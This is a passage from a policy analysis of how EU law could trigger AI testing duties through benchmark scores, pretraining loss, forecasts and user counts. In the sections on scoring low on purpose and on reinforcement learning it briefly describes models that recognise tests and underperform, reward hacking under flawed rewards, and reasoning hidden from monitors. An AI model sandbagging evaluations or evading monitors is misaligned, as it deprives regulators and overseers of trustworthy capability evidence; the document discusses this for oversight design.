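A regulator can run the benchmarks on an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after release, when people who want to misuse it have copies too. Before then, it is as hard for outsiders to test as a closed model.

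A company that keeps a model for internal use doesn't need test results to attract customers. Its engineers probably still run tests to see whether training is going well, but they may choose different tests from those used for released models, use unofficial settings and not publish the results. These results could be very useful to a regulator, but the regulator would first have to know that the model exists.

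The bigger problem is that developers' voluntary benchmark testing dates from a time when a good score had no legal consequences. If a high result on GPQA-diamond triggers weeks of expert testing and delays a launch, a developer near the threshold has a reason not to run that benchmark. It could still impress customers with other scores, since *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used for their models.

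A voluntary screen therefore doesn't remove the circularity for the developers most likely to exploit it. Annex XIII of the AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the Commission consider benchmark results but doesn't require anyone to produce them. If every provider of a general-purpose model had to run at least the first step, providers could no longer avoid testing duties by staying ignorant of their models' capabilities. The Commission's 10²³ FLOP rule of thumb could identify most of those providers without a test. The duty would then apply to the virology laboratory, if the Commission accepted that its model was general-purpose, and the first step would cost at most about $1,000 and take at most about three days.

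### Dangers a general score leaves out

The screen would probably miss the laboratory's model. Suppose the model's general knowledge is like that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 47% on MMLU-Pro. The laboratory would stop after the first step. Its model might still be better than any other at helping a beginner with a virus, and no question in the basket would reveal that.

Adding a virology benchmark would not be enough to catch a model that specializes in virology, because the formula measures ability shared across the benchmarks, which by definition excludes an unusual talent. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has an overall score of −1.80. If the basket included a fifth test with a multiplier of 2.5, on which the average model got 50%, a perfect result would add 1.25 and bring a model like this to about −0.55, still far below GPT-4o. The law would instead need a separate threshold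 for virology and for each other danger that legislators worried about.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to measure the general capabilities in the Act's definition, and they warn that coding benchmarks would be a poor way to assess biological skills. If the definition covers only models that are advanced across the board, the formula correctly excludes the specialist model, and the flaw is in the law. On a broader reading, a single dangerous skill might be enough to meet the definition, and the formula would measure the wrong thing.

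A high overall score is a limited guide to how well even the best general models do a particular job. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks came from one organisation, so the result may not apply to other work. Still, if topping a general index doesn't show that a model can do an office job well, it may not show much about the model's dangerous skills either.

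### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues require the top three models to score within one percentage point of the maximum. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* requires only a score of at least 80%, and found that at least one of the three companies' model families had reached it on 27 of the 52 benchmarks.

The 2025 basket was close to this point when the study came out. According to the study, HumanEval probably no longer distinguished between frontier models, and MMLU-Pro soon wouldn't either. OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90 on the formula, and o3-mini scored 3.11, so the formula can register at most 1.79 points of improvement beyond o3-mini.

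A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models, but it can't distinguish the most advanced models from those a year behind, because both get almost full marks. The Act's definition depends on that distinction. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as the threshold, many cheap models would enter the class. If it raised the threshold to the level of the current leaders, whether a model qualified would depend on a handful of mislabelled questions. The regulator therefore needs harder benchmarks, but these tend to have longer tasks, which cost more to write, run and mark. It would be difficult to keep them all under $1,000.

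The recent experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests how difficult it is to measure capability precisely enough for a legal trigger. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The measure seems ideal for a law because legislators can understand what it means for a model to do a day's work, but METR has had trouble finding enough long tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set of tasks was nearly saturated and that METR had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person. If a law had set its threshold at 10 hours, neither Anthropic nor a regulator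 could have shown whether the model exceeded it.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% once the calculation included failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are mostly good news for forecasting AI progress, but a legal threshold depends on the horizon's actual length, and a 12-hour estimate that might really be 5 or 28 hours is poor evidence in court.

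METR published new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, though grades had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

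Disagreement over marking is a serious problem for a capability trigger. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in the same way for every developer, but experts have to judge whether a research idea is any good, and two experts may disagree. A company that faced months of extra duties because a panel graded its model "borderline" would have good grounds for an appeal. The legislator could limit such disputes by using tasks that are easy to mark, but those tasks are increasingly uninformative.

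The speed of progress adds to the difficulty. According to Cotra, the time horizon of the best models doubled almost twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and the pace may have increased recently. Even at the older rate, a threshold set at the frontier time horizon in January would be little more than half the frontier by July, when the next six-monthly update would be due.

### What a low score can prove

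A trigger based on test results exempts models that score below a threshold. This treats a low score as evidence that a model lacks certain abilities, but tests provide only weak evidence of that. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, since a model may fail only because the testers elicited its abilities poorly.

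On a benchmark that asks models to find and exploit flaws in software, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of the tests for one common type of flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model, without retraining it, better tools and a better way of working through the problem. It succeeded on 71% of the tests on the first attempt, and on all of them when it could try several times. A capability threshold anywhere between 5% and 71% would have exempted the model in the first test and covered it in the second.

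Hobbhahn and colleagues partly address this problem by specifying how to run the tests. A trigger only needs to compare models, so it doesn't matter if every score is too low, as long as evaluators test all the models in the same way. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons in writing before it answers, sees no worked examples and uses a set level of randomness. Developers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs on each of the others. On the agent tests, the model gets a standard set of tools for running and editing code.

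Fixed rules make the comparison fairer, but they can still favor some models. DeepSeek-R1 scored very poorly because of a token limit that was adequate for models that answered quickly. New kinds of models will keep being tested under rules designed for older ones, and the first few may get misleadingly low scores. A regulator could reduce the harm by rechecking surprisingly low results.

Scores can also be too high. Contamination occurs when benchmark questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so that the model may remember answers instead of working them out. The plan increases this risk because it requires public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models. Contamination can leave a developer with duties that its model's ability doesn't warrant. It may also inflate the reference model's score, which would set the line too high, and a new model with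 the same ability and cleaner training data could then fall below it.

The study suggests that the regulator keep some questions hidden and let developers submit models to them through an online interface. This would reduce contamination, but developers could no longer check privately whether their models meet the trigger, and the government would have to maintain the questions.

Any test done before release would be less reliable for models that learn while people use them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that such testing can't put a limit on a model's abilities if the model improves with repeated attempts. Epoch checks for this by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no sign of improvement.

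Better measurement may not bring reassurance. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that people expect a good test to show that AI is still safely limited, but that at some point a correct test will show the opposite. A testing duty's trigger would then, in a sense, have worked, because a high score brings the duty into force. The result would be a much bigger problem for a developer who had hoped to use the test to show that its model was harmless.

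### Scoring low on purpose

The errors described so far are unintentional, but a developer whose model is near the capability threshold would benefit from a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider developers who deliberately make a model worse at the benchmarks or make only a half-hearted effort to elicit its abilities, and they propose three remedies.

They expect reputation to partly deter companies from scoring low on purpose, because a low score makes a model look weak to customers. This is convincing for a company that sells a general chatbot in a crowded market, but reputation does little to deter a company that keeps its model to itself or sells it for one specialised purpose. The deterrent also depends on the regulator publishing the scores. If the official results are confidential, a company can report a poor GPQA-diamond score to the AI Office and advertise its excellent results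 on other tests.

The study would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. The ban is worth having because it makes one kind of cheating a clear breach, but it is harder to enforce. The study relies on statistical analysis and whistleblowers, and a small team might not have anyone willing to report a breach. The ban also doesn't cover other ways to get a low score, such as running the tests carelessly.

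The third remedy is for the regulator to run the tests again. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer says it used, the regulator's result counts. This is the best of the three remedies because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives or on an informant. In the worked example, chance would usually explain a difference of two or three points between two sets of GPQA-diamond runs, so a re-run score of 50% instead of 42% would be hard to attribute to chance. At about $1,000 per benchmark, even the AI Office's small team could check a random sample of developers each year, and the prospect of a check should deter many of the others.

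To re-run a developer's tests, the regulator needs access to the same version of the model, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand it. Re-running the developer's own method also can't show whether a better method would have worked, so it is most useful for tests with fixed instructions and least useful for agent tests, where Hobbhahn and colleagues expect half-hearted efforts to be easiest. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and underperform without any instruction from the developer, and such a model may score just as low when the regulator tests it.

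### Capability on the four questions

A developer can get a capability score only once there is a model to test, months after it can know the training compute. The screen takes days, so the developer can still have a score before release. But the score comes too late to prevent harm during training, and possibly harm during the tests themselves.

An outsider with access to the model can check a benchmark score more directly than a compute figure, by rerunning the test for about $1,000. A regulator without access has to rely on the score the developer reports. For the open-ended tasks that METR has started to use, checking a score also requires finding experts who agree on the grade.

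A developer that doesn't need good public scores loses very little by staying below the threshold. It can skip the test where the law allows, or run it badly. This would be much riskier if every provider had to run the first step and the regulator carried out random checks. A company whose sales depend on benchmark results is already less able to hide them.

Capability scores track general ability better than training compute does while the benchmarks are hard enough, and they would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B. They do worse with narrow skills and with any model whose abilities the standard procedure doesn't bring out. The regulator also has to keep replacing the benchmarks, and each replacement is likely to cost more than the last.

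## Pretraining loss and forecasts as early signs of capability

Companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run usually have some idea of what the model will be able to do. The circularity problem assumes that nobody knows this until somebody tests the model. If a developer can estimate a model's capability early, and a regulator can check the estimate, a law could use the estimate instead of a test result to trigger the testing duty. The best candidate for the basis of such an estimate is pretraining loss, which developers of language models calculate anyway.

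### What the number measures

During pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 90% the loss would be 0.11. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

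Measuring pretraining loss takes almost no extra computation, because training consists of calculating the loss on a batch of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Developers also measure the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. This requires running the model once through a fairly small amount of text.

Loss is also predictable, because it follows the scaling laws that Weng describes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. The developer can then compare the estimate with the actual loss during training.

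### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading AI companies used to keep their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

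Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In the key passage, quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicted further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. OpenAI's best internal model was already at 0.732, according to 机器之心, so at the 2026 pace the company would reach that range in about two and a half months.

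Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in the same post that disclosed how little compute most recent Claude models had needed. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he thought a limit based on loss had serious drawbacks. He wanted developers to also track finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

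Both men were writing about the pace of development, not about which models a law should cover. Pachocki came closest to the legal question when he suggested that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them, but he was proposing a norm among companies, not a legal duty.

A limit on development that stops a harmless model could waste an entire research programme, whereas a testing trigger that catches one wastes a few weeks of testing. More false alarms are therefore acceptable with a testing trigger, but missing models that should be tested is as serious a problem as it is with a compute threshold.

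### What reinforcement learning does to the estimate

Developers measure pretraining loss before the last stages of training, so it does not reflect capabilities the model gains later. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks such as coding problems. This can make the model much more capable.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these figures:

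| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 22 points apart. Epoch has estimated that the frontier rises 16.6 points a year on its own version of the index, so the gap equals roughly 16 months of progress at that rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

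A law requiring tests of any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted o3, which was more capable by 12 points. The gap in coverage would also have lasted a long time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

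Loss still contains useful information. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither model had the extra training in reasoning that produced o1. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A legislature could therefore treat a low loss as a reason to require tests, but it should not exempt a model because its loss is high.

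Even when loss is used only as a lower bound, the gain in capability for a given drop in loss varies. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the company's best internal model in November, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points.

Accounting for when the developer finished the model can improve the estimate, since post-training methods get better over time. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their index scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight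 models improved overall.

A loss threshold would therefore need regular revision, as a compute threshold does. Ivanov's result is encouraging because the formula is simple and fits well, but he fitted it to existing models and doesn't know whether it holds for closed ones. A legal threshold could also change the trend, because companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning if a low loss brought extra duties. Capability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it has so far.

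### Why two companies' losses can't be compared

In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss is less than a third of GPT-4o's, although the two models' index scores are only three points apart. The companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

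Loss per token depends partly on how text is split into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the first company reports an average loss of 0.9 per token and the second reports 0.6. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they were.

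The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters. Ivanov adjusted his figures to remove the effect of tokens and used only text newer than the models' training data. He also found that using web pages, code or miscellaneous text made little difference to his main result. This partly answers the criticism of OpenAI's curve that recent models may do well on its test because their training concentrated on code. Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data, a weakness that Ivanov's comparison doesn't address.

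### Raising the loss on purpose

To avoid a loss trigger, a developer would need a model that was good at its job but bad at predicting text. This is easy in principle. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe a model that never produces the letter Z but could be extremely capable. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

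Nobody would get away with that. The harder cases are changes that a company might make for good technical reasons, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or adopting an unusual way of dividing text into tokens. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's list includes changing how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of pretraining, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. He thinks such changes could raise the measured loss without making the model any worse after reinforcement learning.

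They would also do the developer almost no commercial harm, since no customer buys a model for its pretraining loss, whereas a low benchmark score can embarrass a company. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agreed that loss would be very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim thought it harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless the developer knew which text the regulator would use and sabotaged the model on it, which is a reason to keep the text secret.

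A company could also stay above the line honestly by pretraining a smaller model and giving it more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that this would be less safe, because a flawed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model also showed the most awareness of being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it. A testing duty would push companies towards reinforcement learning, though less strongly than a ban on further pretraining would.

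To check a declared loss, a regulator would need a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Companies don't normally sell that version, so the law would have to make them keep it. The regulator would also need fresh, secret text and a standard way to adjust for tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. Detecting manipulation is harder. They propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

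An auditor with that much access could also run the inexpensive benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. The main reason to look at loss as well is that it is available earlier, before reinforcement learning has made the model more capable and possibly more dangerous.

### How well forecasts have done

Forecasting a model's loss is easier than forecasting its capabilities. In one experiment, researchers used results from smaller models to predict how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the benchmarks. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, partly because those scores fluctuated during training. An error of that size on a single benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The experiment also did not have to account for heavy reinforcement learning.

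Forecasts for agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, involve more guesswork. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and then use it to predict the score. The researchers backtested the methods by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results. A method can pass this test and still fail later if the pace of progress changes.

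METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of its later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the old rate and roughly tenfold at the new one. If the best model can manage four-hour tasks and a testing duty begins at 16 hours, the regulator has 14 months to prepare at the old rate and seven at the new one.

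The best score on Epoch's index also began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on that kind of work, which may explain the result.

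With errors this large, a law that relied on forecasts would have to apply the duty whenever a model might plausibly cross the capability threshold, not only when the developer's best guess was that it would. Data protection law similarly requires an assessment of projects that are "likely" to be risky. The developer would usually make the forecast and would have a reason to guess low. A regulator could ask for the projections that managers used to approve the training budget, since a company has less reason to understate a model's capabilities when deciding whether to fund its training.

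The fifteen-person virology laboratory may have no such projections and no earlier models like its own to extrapolate from. Its model's loss on general text would probably be unremarkable. A regulator with access could instead measure the loss on recent virology papers, which would take little effort, and look more closely if it were unusually low. But predicting the next word of a paper is different from helping a beginner whose experiment has failed, and nobody can reliably infer the second ability from the first. Even for general models, no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's curve.

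## User reach as a trigger

Compute, benchmark scores and pretraining loss are all ways to estimate what a model can do. The case for using reach as a trigger has little to do with capability, because even a mediocre model can do harm if enough people rely on it.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it hardly matters with a thousand users, but with fifty million it could change a public debate. The same goes for a model that repeats gender stereotypes in its stories or gives misleading answers about climate change. These harms can happen without anyone misusing the model. Röttger and his colleagues think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they are almost certain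 that its milder harms are already happening.

These harms need different tests from the ones described so far. In the draft of the EU's code of practice discussed in the study, the four main risks all came from frontier capabilities, and discrimination and harm to democratic processes were secondary. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not make a chatbot less biased, although the reports the code requires on each model could cover bias. A law that made the developer of a popular but ordinary model test it for virology skills would probably waste the testers' time.

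### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it input that it responds to. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article that a model wrote or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If such indirect exposure were included, nearly every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

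People get access to a model through a chat interface or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to it. The study proposes a measure for each situation:

| How people get access | What the company hosting the model counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface with accounts | Registered users who send more than N requests in a set period | Few, since one account is usually one person |
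| Chat interface without accounts | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Account holders who make more than N requests | One account may serve an app with many users |

The period would be a month. N should be more than one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The study rejects counting API requests, because one customer can make a huge number. It also rejects public signs of popularity, such as downloads and news coverage, because they don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys would fail because the AI Act regulates models, and people who know they use ChatGPT often don't know which model answers them.

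The numbers therefore have to come from the model's host, which may be a cloud company rather than the developer. Each host above a reporting threshold would send the regulator monthly figures for each general-purpose model, and the regulator would add them up. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator could instead aim to cover 90% of all use, or the 100 largest hosts. The trigger for testing duties would be in the millions of users.

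These figures are guesses, as the study states, because nobody will know how users are spread across models until the reports arrive. It suggests that reporting start several months before the regulator fixes the thresholds. It leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

Suppose a developer has 1.2 million users on its own chatbot and 4,000 API customers in the EU. One of those customers runs a homework app with 2.5 million users, and a cloud company resells the model to another 900 businesses. The developer can see 1,204,000 users, but the combined reports total 3,704,900. If the trigger were 3 million users, the model would cross it only because the homework company also has to report.

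The total may be too high, though, because some people use the same model in more than one place. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to make a negligible difference. That may be true on average, but if 800,000 of the pupils also used the developer's chatbot, the true number would be about 2.9 million, and the model would be below the threshold.

### Ten thousand registered business users

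Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but the Act doesn't define "registered". The obvious reading is that a business counts if it has an account with the developer. It is less clear how to count a freelancer who signs up with a personal address, or a company where 300 employees have separate accounts. A business that downloads an open model without creating an account is probably not registered with anyone.

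Resale makes users harder to count. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon has those customers' accounts. If only the developer's own accounts count, a developer could have many business customers using its model through resellers but few registered users. The phrase "made available to" suggests a much broader reading. A cloud company with 50,000 European business customers arguably makes a model available to all of them on the day it adds the model to its catalogue, even if none of them ever tries it. Under that reading, the developer would at least know before launch whether its model meets the threshold, but the trigger would also cover obscure models that nobody uses.

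Even an accurate count of businesses is a poor measure of how many people a model affects. The model in the example has 4,900 business customers, so the presumption wouldn't apply, although about 3 million people use it. A bookkeeping model sold to 10,000 shops with three employees each would meet the threshold with at most 30,000 users.

### How user counts work under the Digital Services Act

The EU has used a reach trigger for several years. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to minors, elections and public security, and undergo yearly independent audits. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to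 assess the risks of illegal products, two years after designating it as subject to these duties, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Companies count their own users and publish the results. The Commission lists these figures with a warning that it hasn't necessarily accepted the method behind them. It can set a common method through secondary legislation, but Euronews (2025) reported in March that it had not done so and that companies' numbers could differ as a result.

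The German fashion retailer Zalando went to court over how to count its users. It sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated from the other sellers' share of sales. The threshold is 45 million, so whether Zalando met it depended on the counting method.

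The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could assume they all had (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). The court also rejected the argument that the rules were too uncertain. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and complained that the law would apply unevenly without a common method.

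The ruling is useful for a regulator because it means a company gains nothing from keeping poor records. If a similar principle applied to AI models, a developer that couldn't say which of its models each customer had used might have to count every customer for every model. But the DSA counts people who merely see a seller's information, which Röttger and colleagues would call indirect exposure, so the two counts are not interchangeable.

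ChatGPT's case was slower, although nobody disputed that it had enough users. OpenAI publishes a six-month average of monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature only. That average was 41.3 million for the period to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous report (Search Engine Land). Since use was growing so fast, the monthly figure had probably passed 45 million by the end of that period. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed an average of 120.4 million. The Commission then had to decide whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for classifying it as one. By April 2026 the average was about 159 million and the Commission was still deciding (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

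On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply, so the extra duties start about fourteen months after it reported more than twice the number of users required for designation. ChatGPT's average number of users has since risen again, to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

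The designation doesn't settle anything under the AI Act, because it covers a service and OpenAI can change the model behind that service at any time. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* also warns that nobody should use the company's user count for any other purpose.

### China's trigger: services that can move public opinion

China uses influence on the public as a trigger without needing a user count. Since 2018 it has required security assessments from online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". China Justice Observer describes these as services that let the public express opinions or that can mobilise people to take part in particular activities. Examples in the rules include forums, chat rooms, short videos and livestreams. Providers carry out the assessments themselves.

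A company can tell before launch whether it is building a chat room. It has to do the assessment at launch, and again if the number of users changes significantly or illegal information spreads. "Capacity" here refers to the kind of service, so nobody has to measure how persuasive the service is.

The same phrase now determines which generative AI services need an assessment and a filing with the authorities. The authorities seem to apply it broadly, although a private conversation with a chatbot isn't obviously a channel for public opinion. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* reports that companies had filed 988 generative AI services by 30 June 2026 and registered another 598 applications that use an already filed model. The consultancy concludes that any use of an AI model requires one procedure or the other. It sells help with these procedures, so it has some reason to read the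 rules broadly, but the totals suggest that it is roughly right about products aimed at the public. Services that a company uses only internally are exempt, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

In practice, the trigger is close to "offered to the public in China". This avoids the circularity but requires assessing many harmless products. The content of the assessment also reflects the government's priorities. DigiChina's *Translation* notes that the potential to destabilise public opinion is a key part of how the Chinese government defines cybersecurity. A service could satisfy a regulator on that point without anyone checking whether it can help build a weapon.

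Newer Chinese rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, add a user count as a trigger. They cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service bots or work assistants. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), a provider must assess such a service at launch, when new technology changes it substantially, and when it has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The launch assessment happens before anyone knows how popular the service will be, and the user count triggers another assessment of the few that become popular.

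### Why reach comes too late

A model has no users before its release, so a trigger based on reach alone can't require testing before then and may not require it for some time afterwards. The monthly count that Röttger and colleagues propose would react faster than the DSA's six-month average. But if a model gained a million users in its first week, it would still be on the market for another three weeks before its host reported them, and testing would take further weeks.

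This is less of a problem for an established product. A company that plans to put a new model into a chatbot with 100 million users knows roughly how many people will use the model on the first day. Under the DSA, once the Commission has designated a service, the company must assess the risks of any new function likely to have a critical impact before deploying it. A similar rule for AI models could require companies with a large existing audience to test models before release. Like a user count, it would not cover a newcomer's first model.

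A late test is still useful for slow harms such as bias, because the effects build up over many conversations and the company can correct the model. But if a model can help with a cyberattack, the harm could happen during a two-month delay, since a single competent attacker is enough.

### Models with no users to count

Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues leave out this private use because they don't expect it to reach millions of people. Companies that host an open model for others would still have to report, so the gap is fairly small if the concern is bias. It is much larger for misuse, because a person who wants to do harm has good reason to use a private copy. A regulator also can't easily act on a high count. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January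 2025, while anyone could still download the weights.

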